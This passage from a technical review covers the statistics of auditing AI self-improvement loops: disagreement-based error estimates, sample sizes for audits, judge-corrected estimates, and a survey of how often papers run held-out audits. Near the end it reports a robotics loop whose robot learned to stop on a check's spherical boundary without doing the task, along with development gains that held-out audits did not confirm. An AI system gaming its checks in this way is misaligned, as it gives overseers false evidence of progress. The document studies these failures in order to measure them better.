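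A simple example shows why disagreement between runs can match their error rate. Suppose many training runs split 70%, 20% and 10% between three answers to a question. Two random runs agree with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, so they disagree 46% of the time. Suppose also that the runs are calibrated as a group, so that answers given by 70% of runs are right 70% of the time, and likewise for the other shares. A random run gives the first answer with probability 0.7, and that answer is right with probability 0.7, so it contributes 0.7² to the accuracy. Adding the contributions of the other two answers gives 0.54 again, so the error rate is also 46%.

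The estimate depends on the calibration assumption. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, replied that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when the estimate matters most. Checking calibration on new data also requires labels. Jiang and colleagues themselves saw the match fail for some changes of image type, such as when pretrained networks that had learned from photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches.

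The same calculation applies to repeated samples from one language model. The imaginary models A and B both split 80–20 on every yes-or-no question, so two samples from the same model disagree 32% of the time. But A's error rate is 26% and B's is 74%.

Training on agreement makes the estimate worse still. Once each model always gives its most common answer, disagreement and the estimated error are both zero, but the real error is 10% for Model A and 90% for Model B. The estimate would stay valid only if accuracy rose to 100% along with agreement, which the reward does not ensure. Rewarding confidence likewise worsens any estimate based on token probabilities. In the TTRL run where Wang and colleagues saw nearly unanimous votes for almost entirely wrong answers, the disagreement rate would have suggested near-perfect accuracy.

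### How precise a small audit is

The simplest audit runs the starting and final versions on the same n labelled items. Each item counts as +1 if the model gained it, −1 if the model lost it, and 0 if nothing changed. Let q be the share of items whose correctness differs between the two versions, and D the gain in accuracy. The average of these values is D and the average of their squares is q, so the variance is q − D² and

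standard error of the gain = √((q − D²) / n)

Suppose the final version gains 12.5% of the items and loses 7.5%, so q = 0.2 and D = 0.05. With 64 items, that is about eight gained and five lost. The standard error is √(0.1975 / 64), or 5.6 percentage points, which is larger than the net gain of 5 points.

Such an audit would find a statistically significant gain only about 15% of the time. The measured gain would have to be about 11 points to reach significance, so any significant gain it found would be at least twice the true gain.

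The usual target is an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the 5% two-sided level. That requires

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − D²) / D²

| True gain | Items needed, q = 0.1 | Items needed, q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 620 |
| 3 points | 860 | 1,740 |
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,920 |
| 1 point | 7,840 | 15,690 |

An audit needs about four times as many labelled items to detect a gain half as large. Studies of self-improvement often report gains of one to five points on benchmarks with 30 to 500 questions.

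Testing both versions on the same items saves a lot of labels. If the starting version scored 60% on one set and the final version 65% on another, each set would need about 1,470 items, for a total of 2,940 instead of 620. The saving is smaller for essays or advice, where a person has to grade both versions' answers to each of the 620 items.

#### What 64 unused items achieved

Hu and Tang tested small audits on 151 runs of loops that chose between instructions using 16 questions. The real gain averaged 6.2 points. Because of the winner's curse, the loops' own scores overstated it by 10.8 points on average, and a single report was typically off by 15.5 points (root-mean-square error). They then scored the first instruction and the one in use after 19 rounds on items not used for selection.

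| Estimate of the gain | Average bias (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Loop's own score, 16 questions | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Audit with 16 unused items | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 32 unused items | −0.1 | 7.7 |
| Audit with 64 unused items | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit with 128 unused items | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Even 16 unused items removed the average bias, and more items mainly made each estimate more reliable. Going from 16 to 64 items roughly halved the typical error, as the formula predicts. Part of the remaining error arises because Hu and Tang measured the "true" gains on only 300 items.

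The 64-item audit took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number the loop used to score candidates. It would usually show that a claimed gain of 25 points was really 5, but it couldn't show whether a gain of 5 points was real.

A correction that used no extra labels did less well. Hu and Tang used the loop's own records to estimate how much of each winner's lead was luck, and reduced the reported gains accordingly. The average bias fell to 0.7 points, but the typical error was still 10.7 points, the same as with a 16-item audit.

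An audit can also be too small to give a better estimate than a good selection set. When the loops selected on 256 questions, their own scores had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for a 64-item audit. The audit was unbiased and the loops' scores were 1.8 points too high on average, but for a single run the loop's own score was usually closer to the true value.

### Correcting many judge scores with a few labels

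If 620 expert labels are too expensive, a model judge can grade thousands of answers and the experts can grade a small random sample of them. Prediction-powered inference combines the two:

estimate = average judge score on N unlabelled items + average of (true score − judge score) on n labelled items

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of 2,000 unlabelled answers. Experts check another 100 answers and find that 70 are right, but the judge accepts 82 of them. The judge's acceptance rate is therefore about 12 points too high, and the corrected estimate of accuracy on the 2,000 answers is 80 − 12 = 68%.

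The variance also has two parts:

variance = variance of the judge's scores / N + variance of (true score − judge score) / n

If the judge's 12-point excess comes from accepting 14 wrong answers and rejecting 2 right ones, the combined estimate has a standard error of 3.9 points, compared with 4.6 from the 100 expert labels alone. Adding the 2,000 judge grades reduces the error about as much as adding 37 expert labels would. Weighting the judge's contribution by about 0.68, the best value here, raises the equivalent to about 53 labels.

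*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the method as one that assumes judges are biased and corrects for the bias statistically. More judge grades reduce the variance without adding bias, but they can't remove the part of the variance that depends on the number of labels.

#### Labels from before training are not enough

A correction for the judge's error has to be measured on the same version of the model it is applied to. In Zhou's experiment with word problems, labelling the starting model's answers would show that the judge overstated accuracy by 50.7 points. Subtracting that from the 93.8% of answers the judge accepted after training gives an estimated accuracy of 43.1%, but true accuracy had stayed at about 20%. Labelling a fresh set of the trained model's answers would show that the judge now overstated accuracy by 73.6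 points.

A second family of methods, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) contrasts with prediction-powered inference, starts from the judge's error rates. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, use the relation

expected acceptance rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true accuracy

where TPR is the share of right answers the judge accepts and FPR the share of wrong ones. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, a true gain of 10 points looks like 6. Dividing by 0.6 restores the right size but also multiplies the variance by 1/0.6², or 2.8.

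This only works while the error rates stay the same. Luo and Gao, who work on Meta's business agents, say the rates need to be measured again after any change to the product, its traffic, the guidelines or the judge. A self-improvement loop changes the product in every round, so it needs new labels more often than most systems do.

#### How far a judge can reduce the number of labels

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the same idea into a way of planning a study. Let n* be the number of human labels a study would need without a judge, N the number of items the judge grades, and ρ the correlation between human ratings and the values predicted from the judge's. Rearranging Kim's variance formula gives the number of human labels needed with the judge:

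n = N / (1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − ρ²))

With n* = 200, ρ² = 0.7 and 2,000 judge grades, 65 human labels are enough. More judge grades cannot reduce that number below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here. A weak judge saves very few labels. For n* = 100 and ρ² = 0.1, doubling the judge's grades from 200 to 400 reduces the human labels needed from 95 to 92.

For an audit of a gain, ρ must measure how well changes in the judge's grades track changes in correctness. A judge that easily separates good answers from terrible ones may be much worse at tracking these changes. If ρ² were 0.5 for such changes, the audit of 620 items would still need at least 310 labelled ones. Researchers also have to estimate ρ² from a pilot study, and if the estimate is too high, the audit will be too small.

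Kim suggests using more of the labels on the kinds of item where the judge is least reliable. In the examples, this reduced the number of labels needed by at most 12.9%, and by barely 2% when the judge's reliability differed only moderately between the two kinds of item.

### The factor-of-two limit

Model judges are appealing largely because they might grade new models stronger than themselves. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved that they save few labels there. If a judge agrees with the true grades no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly, even unlimited judge grades can at most halve the number of labels needed for the same precision.

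The proof has two steps. The first shows that no unbiased method of combining labels and judge grades beats the best-weighted version of prediction-powered inference, which multiplies the effective number of labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

The second shows that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 when

0.5 ≤ judge's agreement with the true grades ≤ model's accuracy

For example, a model might get 90 of 100 answers right while the judge grades ten of the 100 incorrectly, so the judge agrees with the true grades 90% of the time. The table shows how much 100 labels could be worth when combined with unlimited judge grades.

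| The judge's ten mistakes | ρ² | Effective labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects 10 right answers | 0.44 | 180 |
| Rejects 5 right answers, accepts 5 wrong ones | 0.20 | 125 |
| Rejects 1 right answer, accepts 9 wrong ones | 0.04 | 104 |

The judge's usefulness depends on whether it can pick out the model's ten wrong answers. In the last row it catches only one, so its grades carry almost no information despite 90% agreement. A high agreement rate therefore doesn't show that a judge can replace labels, though it is the usual argument for trusting one.

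The theorem assumes that each answer is scored right or wrong, that the labelled items are a random sample, and that the method treats the judge as a black box. For judges that give probabilities instead of verdicts, Dorner and colleagues proved the same limit only for prediction-powered inference. Their theorem is also about one model's accuracy, so it doesn't directly cover the difference in accuracy between two versions.

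In their tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of chat comparisons, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two in nearly every case, and was often much smaller. With right-or-wrong grades, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when a leading model judged the far weaker Llama-2-7B. When Llama-3.1-405B gave probabilities instead, the saving also slightly exceeded a factor of two for Llama-3-70B, which was about five points less accurate than the judge.

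The limit loosens when judging is easier than answering. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, it could multiply the value of labels by up to four. Dorner and colleagues note this exception and another for specialised judges trained on plenty of data. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that corrected judge scores can be more precise than human labels alone, but only for some combinations of judge quality and model accuracy. Kim's reduction from 200 labels to 65 requires ρ² = 0.7, which for right-or-wrong scores means the judge must be more reliable than the model.

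The formula for the best possible saving still applies to Zhou's trained model, although the theorem doesn't, because the model's accuracy was far below 50%. The judge accepted 93.8% of answers, while 20.2% of all answers were right. Even if it accepted every right answer, ρ² would be below 0.02, so 100 labels plus any number of the judge's grades would be worth at most 102 labels.

#### Thirty-two judges, about two votes

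Adding judges helps less than their number suggests, because they make many of the same mistakes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models answer three sets of questions about language, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Based on which answers they got right and wrong, the 32 judges were worth 1.97 to 2.23 independent votes.

The standard formula for k votes whose errors have an average correlation r is

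effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.46, 32 judges are worth 2.1 independent votes, and an infinite number would be worth 2.2. Li and colleagues also compared the panels with the full spread of human answers to each question, since people often disagree about them. By that measure the panels were worth 2.3 to 3.8 people, and more judges of the same kind would raise that by at most about 6%.

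Changing which judges were on the panel helped more. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate models with weaker ones that made different mistakes raised another measure of the panel's effective size by 25% to 56%. Majority-vote accuracy also rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. Finding those replacements required the human labels.

### How often studies run an audit

In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen and colleagues measured how often researchers run such tests. They searched titles and abstracts on the preprint server arXiv, up to 17 October 2026, for "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. Of the 173 papers they found, 114 described a working improvement loop, reported an experiment and claimed an improvement. In 90 of these, the researchers described their own system as recursively self-improving.

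Of those 90 studies, 54 (60%) tested the final system on fully held-out tasks. Another 14 also used their test tasks for selection, five used held-out tasks for only part of the headline result, eight didn't report this, and nine had no test beyond the tasks used for development. Only 20 studies (22%) ran the whole loop at least twice and audited the results. A different seed can turn a gain into a loss, so a large audit of a single run can show that one system improved but not that the method works.

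Fifty-one percent of the studies gave a measure of uncertainty for their main result. Eleven reported the checkpoint that scored best on the test benchmark.

#### Who did the coding

The true figures for held-out testing are probably lower. A language-model assistant read each paper, proposed the codes and cited the supporting passage. A human then coded a random sample of 30 papers without seeing the assistant's codes. The human's codes differed from the assistant's in 177 of 900 cases, and a third reader, who didn't know which codes came from whom, sided with the human in 174 of them.

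One paper later dropped out, which left a sample of 29.

| Reported in the paper | 90 self-described studies | Human-coded sample (29) |
|---|---|---|
| Any test beyond the development tasks | 90% | 83% |
| Tasks unused for any selection | 60% | 41% |
| Audits at several rounds | 43% | 45% |
| Comparison with another method at equal budget | 37% | 34% |
| Two or more audited reruns | 22% | 14% |
| Null control, such as shuffled feedback | 19% | 28% |

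Seven papers in the sample don't call their own systems recursively self-improving. Of the other 22, 45% included tasks that weren't used for selection, and 14% included audited reruns.

Chen and colleagues tightened their rules and recoded the remaining papers, but no human checked most of those codes individually. Of the 90 studies, 22 were in the sample, and 10 of those (45%) tested on unused tasks. The assistant coded 44 of the other 68 (65%) as doing so. The difference could partly be chance, since the sample is small, but the assistant had also been too generous in its first reading of the sampled papers.

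The search also missed work that doesn't use the phrase, including most research on test-time training. For comparison, Chen and colleagues coded 20 well-known self-improvement studies chosen by other researchers. Of these, 95% had at least a partly held-out test and 25% audited reruns, so the shortage of reruns isn't limited to papers that use the phrase.

#### What each claim needs

A study that claims only a better final system doesn't need to show that its loop is repeatable. Chen and colleagues therefore list the evidence needed for each of five claims separately.

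| Claim | Evidence needed | Studies that reported it |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | Starting and final systems compared on tasks unused for selection, at the same evaluation budget, by a grader without the loop's errors | 54 of 90 |
| Gains build up over rounds | Audited scores at several rounds on a fixed set of tasks | 27 of the 45 that claim it |
| The loop works repeatedly | Two or more independent runs of the whole loop, each audited | 20 of 90 |
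| The loop gets better at improving | Earlier and later improvement procedures applied to the same starting system with the same budget | 4 of the 26 that claim it |
| That ability keeps growing | Several such comparisons over time, with the total cost | Not counted |

The first count is based only on whether the tasks were separate, not on whether the grader was independent, so fewer than 54 studies may meet the full standard.

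The number of accepted changes isn't evidence for any of these claims. Chen and colleagues calculate that a loop trying 99 useless changes will accept about four of them if the errors in their scores are independent.

The fourth claim makes self-improvement recursive. Because the system and the procedure that improves it change together, a fair test has to start the earlier and later procedures from the same system. Suppose any procedure adds 10 points to system A and 80 points to system B. If an early procedure worked on A and a later one worked on B, the later one would seem 70 points better, although the two are equally good.

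MetaRSI compared its original and updated improvement procedures by running each on a copy of the same system with the same budget. The original procedure improved its copy by 4.9 points, and the updated one improved its copy by 7.2. In a similar test of AIDE², the two procedures finished at 0.782 and 0.780, and its developers reported the result as inconclusive. Most of the 26 studies compared a changing procedure with a frozen one over a whole run, or made some other comparison. The proposed method did better in 22 of the 23 studies that made any comparison.

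#### When the audit disagreed with the loop

In 24 of the 114 studies, the researchers' own results showed a development gain that an audit confirmed only partly or not at all. The Mendel Gödel Machine, which rewrites the program around a coding model, gained 42.4 points on the 60 tasks used to guide it, rising from 50.8% to 93.2%. Its gains on two held-out benchmarks were substantial but much smaller, at 10.0 and 13.3 points.

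A robotics loop ran for 123 rounds and accepted only changes that passed repeated trials and a held-out task, yet the robot never completed the target task. The program that checked whether the robot had reached an object used a spherical boundary around the object, and the robot learned to stop exactly on that boundary. The held-out task didn't help because it didn't test the target task.

These 24 studies don't show how common such failures are, because 64 of the 90 self-described studies didn't report development and audit scores in a form that would have revealed whether the two disagreed.
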